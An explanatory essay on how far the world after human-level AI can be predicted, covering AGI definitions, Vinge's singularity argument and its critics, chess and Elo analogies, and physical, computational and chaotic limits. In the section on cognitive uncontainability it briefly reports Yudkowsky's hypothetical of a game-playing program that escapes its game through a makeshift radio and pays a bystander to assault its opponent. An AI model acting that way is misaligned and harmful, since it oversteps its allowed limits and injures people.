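# How predictable is the world after human-level AI?

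## What it means to predict the world after human-level AI

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that does most cognitive work about as well as a typical human. Forecasters have argued for decades about when it will arrive, but people who agree on the date can still disagree completely about how much we can know in advance about the world that follows. Some writers, following the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, hold that we can't predict that world because minds greater than ours would be making the decisions. Others expect to foresee parts of it, as some people foresaw parts of the nuclear age before 1945.

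If nobody can foresee anything that happens after human-level AI, nobody can prepare for it, and there are no grounds for preferring one way of reaching it to another, such as a slow approach to a fast one or many developers to a single one. Arguments for caution and for speed would both have no basis, because both rest on claims about what happens afterwards. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, noted that warnings about dangerous AI are also predictions, and so only as reliable as prediction in this field generally is. Some institutions already act as though foresight were possible. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reported that Google DeepMind, which considers human-level AI close, had founded an institute to study what comes next, from safety to giving everyone a stake in the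 growth that AI brings.

### The threshold and its names

The most common name for the threshold is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's. The term has never had a settled meaning. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is close to human-level AI as defined above. OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a higher bar, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Caporal, *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*).

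Surveys of experts often ask instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which has two quite different definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and people checked, gives both. Under one, HLMI can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Under the other, machines outperform humans at every task. A system that did nine jobs in ten would meet only the first definition. Wording alone can change an answer by decades. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

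Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans, including large groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks. As a yardstick, Genewein and colleagues propose that a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would perhaps be ten times faster. (The 2010 limit keeps the experts from building a superintelligence to solve the problem.) Caporal notes that Meta's annual report defines superintelligence only as AI that surpasses human intelligence, which could include much weaker systems. The difference matters for forecasting because a world with abundant AI workers of ordinary ability may look quite unlike a world with superintelligence, so a sound forecast of one may not apply to the other.

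AI may reach human level over a stretch of years, although all these definitions suggest that it happens on a particular day. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition, and propose comparing each AI system's score on each faculty with those of a representative sample of adults. A system could then score above the human median on seven faculties and below it on three. By the time AI passes the median on the last faculty, it may have been far above the median on the others for years, which is why Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many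 tasks from the start.

Measured profiles of AI abilities do look uneven. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates that semantic memory, language and social cognition are among the strongest abilities of several current systems, and that action planning and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight) are among the weakest. The profiles are similar across systems but differ from those of humans, which makes it harder to forecast AI abilities by analogy with people. A person who can prove a hard theorem can usually plan a journey too. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that such inferences from one task to another fail badly for AI, because the systems lack some of the processes that link human abilities.

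"After" also has no single starting date because Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it begins to measurably affect society. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

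In late 2026 people disagree about whether AI has already reached human level. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objected that neither man had named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Astra's scores, most of them OpenAI's own figures, are uneven. For example, it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean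 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it, after several independent programs had checked every step. In a note that Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes, Alpöge wrote that Anthropic's model Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Yet Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, spoke of AGI as an ambition even while describing models that help to build their successors, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. Better scores would not settle the disagreement, because people also define AGI differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came when machines acquired language. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who first took up the term, does not apply it to any system that must read the whole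 internet to learn what it knows.

### Four meanings of "predictable"

Sometimes "predictable" means nearly certain, and physics supports a few claims of this strength. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of conservation of energy, which implies that no perpetual-motion machine will ever work. Genewein and colleagues are just as firm that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, though they are unsure about almost everything else.

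A forecast can also be far from certain and still beat a baseline, meaning a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues". Genewein and colleagues estimate yearly growth in the effective computing power available for AI by multiplying three factors, 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for greater spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms, and rounding the product of 11.25 down to ten. Ten years of that growth would multiply effective computing power by ten billion. The figure is startling, but calculating it only requires assuming that the trend continues. A forecaster shows skill only by doing better than that baseline, for instance by predicting when growth will speed up or slow down.

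Predicting can also mean giving calibrated probabilities, which match how often events occur. About 30% of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance will happen. Such a forecaster may be very unsure about the future and still be a good guide to how unsure others should be.

Predicting the world after human-level AI means, at a minimum, ruling out some futures. Armstrong and colleagues hold that every prediction, including conditional statements and proofs of impossibility, constrains what we should expect to see. They apply this test to Bruce Edmonds's argument that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. The argument allows for a program that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so it excludes hardly any future that people care about, even though it sounds like a proof that AI must fail. Grand claims about the world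 after human-level AI, hopeful or bleak, should be tested the same way, by asking which futures they exclude.

Much of the disagreement about foresight arises because people switch between these meanings of "predict". Almost nobody claims that we can be nearly certain what the later world will be like, so rejecting that claim is a weak form of scepticism. A thorough sceptic has to claim that we cannot rule out even one future we would otherwise have taken seriously, which is much harder to defend.

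### Coarse, fine and conditional forecasts

Forecasts can be coarse, covering broad features such as growth rates or which shortages hold the economy back, or fine, covering who does what and when. A coarse forecast can be right even if its inputs contain large errors. For example, Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work will fall at least fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They conclude that the cognitive work AI can already do will become a cheap commodity, and they think this highly plausible even if the numbers are wrong by some orders of magnitude. But we can't tell from this calculation which companies will sell the work or which trades it will affect first.

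A forecast can be so coarse that no outcome would prove it wrong, as with "AI will transform society." A coarse forecast is useful only if the forecaster says what would count against it.

Nearly every forecast about the world after human-level AI is conditional on someone building it. An unconditional forecast also includes the chance that it gets built, which can hide what the forecaster believes about its effects. Suppose one person gives a 50% chance to human-level AI by 2035 and, if it comes, a 40% chance that it doubles economic growth within a decade. Another gives 25% and 80%. Both therefore give a 20% chance that AI comes by 2035 and then doubles growth within a decade. But the second person thinks doubled growth is twice as likely if AI comes, and this conditional estimate is the one that matters for predicting the world afterward.

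Governments need conditional forecasts to choose between policies. As Sarma and colleagues point out, knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help officials judge whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance. For that they need two forecasts, one for the world with the policy and one for the world without it. Only one of those worlds will occur, so the other forecast can never be scored.

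### Keeping score

The usual measure of a probabilistic forecast is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The last column below gives the average score over ten events, eight of which occur.

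| Stated probability | Event occurs | Event does not occur | Average, 8 of 10 occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The calibrated forecaster does best, and false certainty scores worse than admitted doubt. In general, if events of some kind occur with frequency q and the forecaster always says p, the average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures poor calibration and is zero when p equals q. A forecaster can reduce the second term only by distinguishing more likely events from less likely ones. In the table, someone who knew only that such events occur 80% of the time, and always said 80%, would also score 0.16, with perfect calibration but no skill beyond the baseline.

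A recent case shows how much a forecast's score can depend on the wording of the question. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous math problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave only 30%. If a judge counts Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which is one of the seven, as AI solving it, the first group gets a Brier score of about 0.04 and the second 0.49, where lower is better. If the judge decides that a mathematician solved it with AI's help, neither group has a score yet. We can learn almost nothing about either group's calibration from one event, because calibration can only be measured over many.

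Nobody can yet check forecasts about the world after human-level AI against outcomes. Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks resolved forecasts even about AGI's arrival, so the evidence has to be indirect. Arguments from principle start from physical law, or from the goals and rivalries that capable agents would have, and are only as reliable as their premises. Growth models give numerical estimates for the years after human-level AI. These depend on how fast AI speeds up research compared with how fast the research needed for each further advance grows, and Genewein and colleagues warn that early data cannot reliably measure the difference between those two rates. Historical cases concern other thresholds. The record of long-range forecasting shows how well forecasters have done, but mostly on more ordinary subjects. Surveys and forecasting platforms collect opinion, and good calibration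 on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event. Detailed scenarios come closest to a test because graders can compare them with events as the dates pass, but nobody can yet grade the chapters set after human-level AI.

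## The argument that nothing can be known past the threshold

Some people think nobody can forecast the world after superintelligence, however good the evidence. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, call this view the event horizon thesis. It holds that superintelligence will make the world alien and unpredictable in a way that differs in kind from what earlier technologies did. The name comes from black holes, because nobody outside one can see past its event horizon.

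Vinge came to this view through writing fiction. After publishing a story called "Bookworm, Run!" in 1966, he tried to write something like a sequel, about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In a recollection quoted on LessWrong, Vinge concluded that extrapolation breaks down when a writer tries to imagine minds greater than human ones. He thought it would break down for history too once such minds existed.

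### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vinge (1993) set out the argument at a NASA symposium. He took its central mechanism from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 had defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. He called this an intelligence explosion and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought Good had left out the disturbing consequence that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

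Vinge's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Technology will produce minds greater than ours, through AI, through computer networks that "wake up", through close links between people and computers, or through biology.
2. Those minds will drive progress, including progress in making still greater minds, on ever shorter timescales.
3. They will exceed us about as far as we exceed the other animals, which cannot understand what we do.
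4. Changes that people once expected in a million years, if ever, will arrive within a century, and perhaps much faster.
5. The models we use to predict the world will therefore fail, and we cannot know what comes afterwards.

If there is a point past which nothing can be known, it is superintelligence rather than human-level AI. Vinge thought the two were close together. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Anderson later added to a database of predictions, Vinge called the step from one to the other "only a small leap" and said that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". But if the leap takes decades, his thesis doesn't apply to those decades, and forecasters can still study them in the usual ways.

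### Greater minds and faster change

The comparison with animals and the speed of change are separate grounds for Vinge's conclusion, and either could hold without the other. Vinge himself distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that merely runs fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed would not produce any human insight, even after a thousand years of living as a dog.

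Suppose a human-like mind thinks a million times faster than we do, the ratio in one of Vinge's examples. In a week it would do about 19,000 years of thinking, so forecasting its ideas a week ahead would be like forecasting today's ideas from the last Ice Age. Speed therefore shortens the calendar time a forecast can cover. But it does not put any of the mind's ideas beyond human understanding, because if the mind stopped, historians could work through its notes at their own pace and understand them.

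A difference in quality would have the opposite effect. A superintelligence that took a century over each decision would give us plenty of time to study it, but on Vinge's view we still wouldn't understand it. Over the years, he compared humans to simpler and simpler animals. In 2008 he told Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing in their interview. He told *Reason* magazine that events after superintelligence are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

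These two grounds need different evidence. People can use data on research and economic growth to argue about the speed of change. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he had "only analogies to point to" for what life would be like soon after superintelligence, and the analogy he gave, the rise of humankind, is a single case.

### Why nobody can always predict a superintelligence

LessWrong contributors also give a short argument for the thesis. If you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you could handle any problem by working out what it would do and then doing that. You would perform as well as it does, so you would be a superintelligence yourself. Since you aren't one, you can't always predict what it will do.

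This argument shows only that we will fail to predict some of a superintelligence's actions, not all of them. It also applies only to predictions detailed enough to let us copy those actions. Someone can correctly predict that a chess champion will castle early in most games without being able to play at that level. As LessWrong contributors point out, if we knew a superintelligence's goals, we could predict that it would probably achieve them, even if we didn't know how.

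### The 1998 exchange

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organized *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* because most conversations about the idea lacked focus. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and the discussion then continued for two weeks on the Extropians mailing list, whose members were strongly interested in the far future of technology. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted the comments of eight participants under the same title.

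The philosopher Max More doubted that change would come too fast to follow. Even a very fast mind would have to run experiments and wait for the results, find money, and work with slower people and organisations. He also doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly from human-level AI, because cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and had not yet produced anything smarter. But the delays More described matter only as long as the new minds depend on the old economy. When the physicist Gregory Benford made a similar point, Vinge replied that superhuman minds would probably soon have their own infrastructure.

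Hanson objected that the comparison with goldfish assumes a single scale of intelligence on which no creature can understand another far above it. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem to lack abstract thought altogether. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between restricted systems and general ones, which can express a huge range of claims, and humans are already general. Whether one mind can understand the general nature of another then depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds. Groups can also manage systems too complex for any of their members. Hanson thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than stopping at a fixed point.

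Damien Sullivan, another commenter, made a similar argument about computers. A machine with 16 megabytes of memory can handle problems too big for one with 4 kilobytes, but both are computers. A difference in kind would be like the difference between a computer and a wristwatch, and Sullivan thought humans were already on the computer side. His comparison helps forecasters less than it might seem to, because the small machine would need outside storage and a great deal of time to run the large machine's programs, and a forecaster has to finish before the events happen.

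Hanson's argument has a similar weakness. Even if superhuman minds required new concepts of mind, he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain those concepts to us. But an explanation that comes after superintelligence can't help someone making a forecast beforehand. He also suggested that people could develop the concepts themselves, which would help. As an example, he cited how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after a few years of serious work.

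Hal Finney, who wrote the opening posts in the selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), took the comparison with lower animals literally. A butterfly probably understands nothing, but the instinct that keeps it away from large animals also protects it from people who try to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have done very well living around people. In effect, these animals' instincts contain a model of the world that predicts human behaviour in as much detail as they need. Finney's example shows that a creature can roughly predict the behaviour of a far more intelligent one, but not that we already have the right rough model to do so. Evolution fitted the butterfly's instinct to large animals over a very long time, and that instinct does not protect it from insecticide.

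### What the thesis would have to mean

The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained in his comment that people used the word "singularity" for three distinct claims. Verticality is the claim that technological progress becomes extremely fast, Superintelligence that somebody creates superhuman minds, and Unpredictability that nobody can know beforehand what follows. The first two could both be true without the third. Bostrom called Unpredictability a very strong claim because it means not only that we know little about the later world but also that we cannot find out more. He added that anyone who believed it would have no reason to steer towards a good outcome.

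That consequence is unwelcome, but it doesn't refute the thesis. It does conflict with what Vinge wrote in 1993. He compared the coming change to an avalanche and said that people were free to set its initial conditions so that things happened in ways "less inimical than others", though he admitted that the right nudge might not be clear. But we can prefer one set of initial conditions only if we think it makes some later state more likely, which is a prediction about the world past the threshold. In the same essay, Vinge also predicted that superhuman minds would communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows, and would copy and merge parts of themselves.

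Bostrom also distinguished predicting the world past the threshold from imagining what it would be like. We might know that a superintelligence would fill the universe with pleasure and still have no idea what that pleasure would feel like. He granted that posthumans could in this sense be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, though we might still predict much of their behaviour. He suspected that the values of whoever built the first superintelligence would largely determine what followed.

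For the physicist Michael Nielsen, predicting means assigning unequal probabilities to different possible futures. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available evidence made it very likely. Even if our predictions became much less reliable after superintelligence, we could at least try to rule out some possibilities, starting with those that break the laws of physics.

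On this definition, a thorough sceptic has to treat all possible futures as equally likely, but the probabilities then depend on how the futures are listed. If the possibilities are that humans survive or that they die out, each gets 50%. If survival is split into one future where humans govern and another where machines do, extinction gets only a third. Choosing one list over the other already requires some belief about the world past the threshold.

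In an email exchange in July 1998, Dan Clemmensen argued that nobody could assign a probability to any physically possible action by a superintelligence. Hanson answered that Clemmensen probably couldn't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, but that other people could. Clemmensen said he could look it up or ask an expert. Nobody can yet look up how superintelligences behave, so the comparison doesn't show that a method exists, but Hanson was right that one person's failure to think of a method doesn't rule one out.

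The computer scientist Nick Szabo later objected that an unpredictable future is nothing new. He wrote that by this definition the stock market is already "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so is most of the weather. One reader replied that we can predict a great deal about both, since share prices tend to rise over the long run and people who disagree about global warming differ by only a few degrees.

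Szabo's objection and this reply together create a problem for the event horizon thesis. The thesis is probably true if it means only that nobody can foresee the particulars, but then the later world is unpredictable in the same way as next year's stock market. If it means that nobody can foresee even the broad features, it describes a new kind of ignorance. But then it needs an argument that the broad features become unknowable along with the particulars, and Finney's example of insects suggests that a gap in intelligence is not enough to make them so. Sullivan, in the posts by Sullivan, Broderick and Yudkowsky (1998), imagined a complete split between the particulars and the broad features, in which human beings might dissolve into a soup of thinking abilities that no novelist could write about, while an economist recorded a modest rise in national income.

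### Deep Blue and Vingean uncertainty

People cannot predict a stronger chess player's exact moves, but they can predict the result. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. If you could have predicted exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could have played at least as well by making those moves yourself. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, states the general rule that where perfect play is out of reach, nobody can foresee exactly what a more intelligent player will do. Deep Blue's programmers had to give up the ability to foresee its moves, although they knew it would try to win.

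One reader objected that anyone could work out Deep Blue's moves on paper by following its program step by step. That is true in principle, but Finney credited Deep Blue with the ability to look at billions of positions, and a person checking one position a second without stopping would need about 32 years for the first billion. Vinge's principle is about what people can predict with the time and brainpower they have. The principle fails for very simple games. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of noughts and crosses, in which even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy.

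Vingean uncertainty is our state of mind when we face a much stronger player. As we grow more confident of the player's strength, we become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win.

LessWrong contributors use an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue to explain how you can predict who will win a chess game without being able to predict the moves. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5% chance. Your probabilities are sure to be calibrated, because exactly one of the 20 moves will be played, but they show no skill. RandomBlue picks its move at random using those same probabilities. On any given turn, you assign the same probabilities to both opponents' moves, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

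If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect it has seen something you missed, whereas if RandomBlue does, you assume it has blundered. With unlimited time, you could follow every line of play to the end and derive your beliefs about the result from your beliefs about the moves. Since you can't, you have to judge the result from what you know of Deep Blue's aim and skill.

The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, lets us put a number on that confidence. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score in a game is

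E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a gap of 800 points, −D/400 is −2. Since 10^(−2) is 0.01, E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score per game | Weaker player's expected points in 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 24 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 9 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 1 |

The rating formula does not take the moves into account. Someone who did not know the rules of chess could use the ratings to predict the winner of a match between players rated 800 points apart, and would nearly always be right. The weaker player, who knows the rules well, still could not predict the stronger player's next move.

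### How far chess carries over

Forecasting the result of a chess match depends on knowing the players' goals, and we may not know a superintelligence's goal. We know Deep Blue's because its programmers chose it and the rules of chess define winning. If we don't know a superintelligence's goal, we can infer from its ability only that it will probably achieve that goal. This rules out very few futures, unless most goals call for the same means.

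Even when we know an AI's goal, much about the outcome remains unknown. Deep Blue could win with any of a vast number of final positions, and nobody minds which, but people care very much what state the world ends up in. Bostrom pointed out that forecasters who knew a superintelligence would maximise pleasure would still face the hard problem of working out which physical structures would do that.

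The Elo formula also helps predict a winner only when the players are unevenly matched. If two copies of Deep Blue play each other, the rating difference D is 0 and each has an expected score of 0.5. A human spectator can predict that the play will be strong, but not the moves or the winner. Similarly, if several superintelligences were evenly matched, we might not be able to predict which of them would get its way, even if we knew all their goals. Chess ratings are calculated from the results of past games, and nobody has a record of contests between people and superintelligences.

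Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. A strong chess program's moves are uncontainable for a novice, but the novice knows that it won't knock the board over. A superintelligence acting in the world would have no such boundary, because people's knowledge of the world is incomplete, unlike the rules of chess. To show how an agent could have more options than the rules of a game suggest, Yudkowsky imagines a program playing noughts and crosses that finds a way to turn its transistors into a radio. It then gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

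In the strong form of uncontainability, an agent uses facts that we don't know, so we would not recognise its solution even if we saw it in advance. People in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house would have understood a plan to bring in cold water from the river. They would not have understood a sketch of an air conditioner, because they lacked the physics that explains why it works. They could still have guessed that people with far greater knowledge and wealth would keep their houses cool, so the result was easier to foresee than the method. But they could not have foreseen the consequences of the method, such as the electricity it uses. A forecast that a superintelligence will succeed would likewise miss the side effects of its method, some of which might matter more to people than the success does.

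Yudkowsky also notes that an AI less capable than humans overall can still surprise them by searching among options that people find hard to handle. Such surprises can occur well before superintelligence, which fits Hanson's gradually thickening fog better than Vinge's wall.

### What is left of the thesis

Vinge conceded much in his 1998 reply. He restated his position as two claims: that superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and kept the stronger claim only as an intuition. He had also come to think that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no greater than a human intellect, with extraordinarily good intuition beneath it. He added that speculating about superhuman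 minds would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition turned out to be slow.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and found the milder wording hard to object to. But Vinge never fully gave up the stronger claim. Ten years later, he told Orban that he was probably more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people.

Michael Lorrey suggested on the mailing list that the singularity is a horizon, which recedes as people become more capable. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see it that way. He preferred "singularity" because he expected a change as great as the one from a chimpanzee to a human, and doubted that a person would remain the same person through it. But if Lorrey is even partly right, how much we can foresee depends on when we make the forecast and what help we have. Forecasters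 shortly before superintelligence, with help from very capable AI, might foresee more than anyone can today.

The thesis holds up only as a limit on detailed forecasts. Anyone who claims to know which inventions or strategies a superintelligence will choose is claiming to match it in those fields, and Vinge's principle gives us good reason not to believe them. Forecasts of broad results can still be justified, but they need other support, such as knowledge of the agent's goals or a constraint that would bind it however clever it was. The full event horizon thesis is true only if no such support will ever be available, and Vinge said he had only an intuition for that.

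## Predictions from physical limits, goals and competition

Vinge's principle allows forecasts that don't require us to think as well as a superintelligence. Theorists have tried to support such forecasts in three ways. The laws of physics and mathematics limit what any mind can do. An agent's goals suggest what it will try to do, even if we can't foresee how. And if many agents compete, the survivors may have to behave in certain ways, whatever their goals.

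### What physics and mathematics rule out

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Michael Nielsen argued that we can learn a great deal about what future technologies can't do without knowing what those technologies will be. Einstein's special theory of relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. Nobody has seen evidence of such messages, so very likely no AI will signal faster than light. In 1982 two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Their proof used only facts known since the 1920s, so physicists could have derived this limit on all future machines half a century earlier.

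Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on a superintelligence. The table gives an example of each.

| Kind of limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Information can't travel faster than light, and erasing it costs energy |
| Real time | Experiments that nobody can simulate well take as long as they take |
| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials |
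| Ignorance | Every measurement has finite precision |
| Computational complexity | Some problems need more steps than any computer could perform |
| Logic | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop |

The speed of light would prevent a very fast AI spread across the planet from acting as a single mind from moment to moment. Suppose it thinks a million times faster than a person, as in Vinge's example. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, and in that time the AI would do over 18 hours' worth of human thinking. Its parts would have to work independently between messages, like a firm's distant offices in the age of letters.

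Max More points out that even a very fast mind must wait for its experiments. This suggests that after superintelligence, results that need only thought, such as proofs, should arrive sooner than results that need slow experiments. This forecast could fail if simulations became good enough to replace the experiments, but Genewein and colleagues name organisms, economies and the weather among the things that are hard to simulate precisely.

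Other limits are firm but too far from present technology to help us predict much. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. One watt could therefore in principle erase about 350 billion billion bits a second, far more than any present chip can with the same power. Genewein and colleagues concede that their list doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. Nielsen was also unsure whether we could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop.

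### Hard problems and good approximations

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. One of Nielsen's examples is Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of a huge circuit given only a compressed description of it. Mathematicians have proved that no ordinary computer can solve this problem efficiently. We can therefore predict that even a superintelligence running on ordinary computers will fail on large enough cases. Nielsen said that quantum computers can't solve it efficiently either, but nobody has proved that yet.

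But hardly anyone needs to solve Succinct Circuit Value. For more useful tasks, the theorems usually concern perfect solutions, and people are happy with good ones. Genewein and colleagues are sure that a superintelligence won't play provably perfect chess, because the tree of moves is too large to search. Chess programs already play superbly without searching it all. To predict that AI will fail at something useful, we would need a proof that no good approximation exists, and theorists understand approximations much less well than exact solutions. Genewein and colleagues add that, for many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation can be may be to find it and run it.

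Many supposed limits in computer science are also conjectures. One is the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. With 20 variables there are about a million combinations, and with 40 about a trillion. Clever methods can reduce the work, but the hypothesis is that it will always grow exponentially with the number of variables.

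In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), on which hundreds of studies rely. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, a prominent sceptic of the hypothesis, were helping to organise an independent review. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI had checked its proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Computer scientists still describe the result differently. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) calls the hypothesis false, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says only that the two companies' preprints claim to refute it.

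If the proofs hold, many experts relied for 27 years on a limit that did not exist. But the proofs have had no practical effect so far. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's method would beat the best earlier ones on general 3-SAT puzzles only once the puzzles had about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Brunner and colleagues also show that a weaker hypothesis, which is still plausible, supports the usual way of arguing that other problems are hard. Someone who used the original hypothesis to predict that large 3-SAT puzzles would stay out of reach would have been right so far, even if the hypothesis is false.

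### Pinball and the limits of foresight

Chaos limits prediction even when the rules are simple and computing power is unlimited, because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates how fast these errors grow for an idealised ball that bounces without friction between three disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are at least 5 cm wide.

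If the ball's path is off to one side by a tiny distance d, the ball hits the curved disk where the surface is tilted differently, by an angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles this angle, so the ball leaves in a direction that is off by at least 2d/R. The next disk is at least L away, so the error is at least L × 2d/R when the ball gets there. With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. After N bounces, it is at least 5^N times d.

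| Bounces | Error has grown by a factor of | Size of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0000001 mm, about one atom |
| 4 | 625 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 390,625 | 0.04 mm |
| 12 | 244,140,625 | 24 mm |

After 12 bounces the error exceeds the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the game any further, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. The quantum limit for an object as heavy as a steel ball is much finer than that, and a ball placed that precisely could be predicted for roughly 20 bounces. This correction hardly weakens the argument, because measuring the starting position a million times more precisely would add fewer than nine bounces.

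The weather is chaotic too. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, note that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than guesses based on a place's past climate. We can still estimate from past records how often it rains in London in July, though not whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. Averages can therefore be predictable even when individual events aren't. In some chaotic systems, however, the averages themselves shift unpredictably or depend on how the system started, and a society that AI is transforming might well be one of them.

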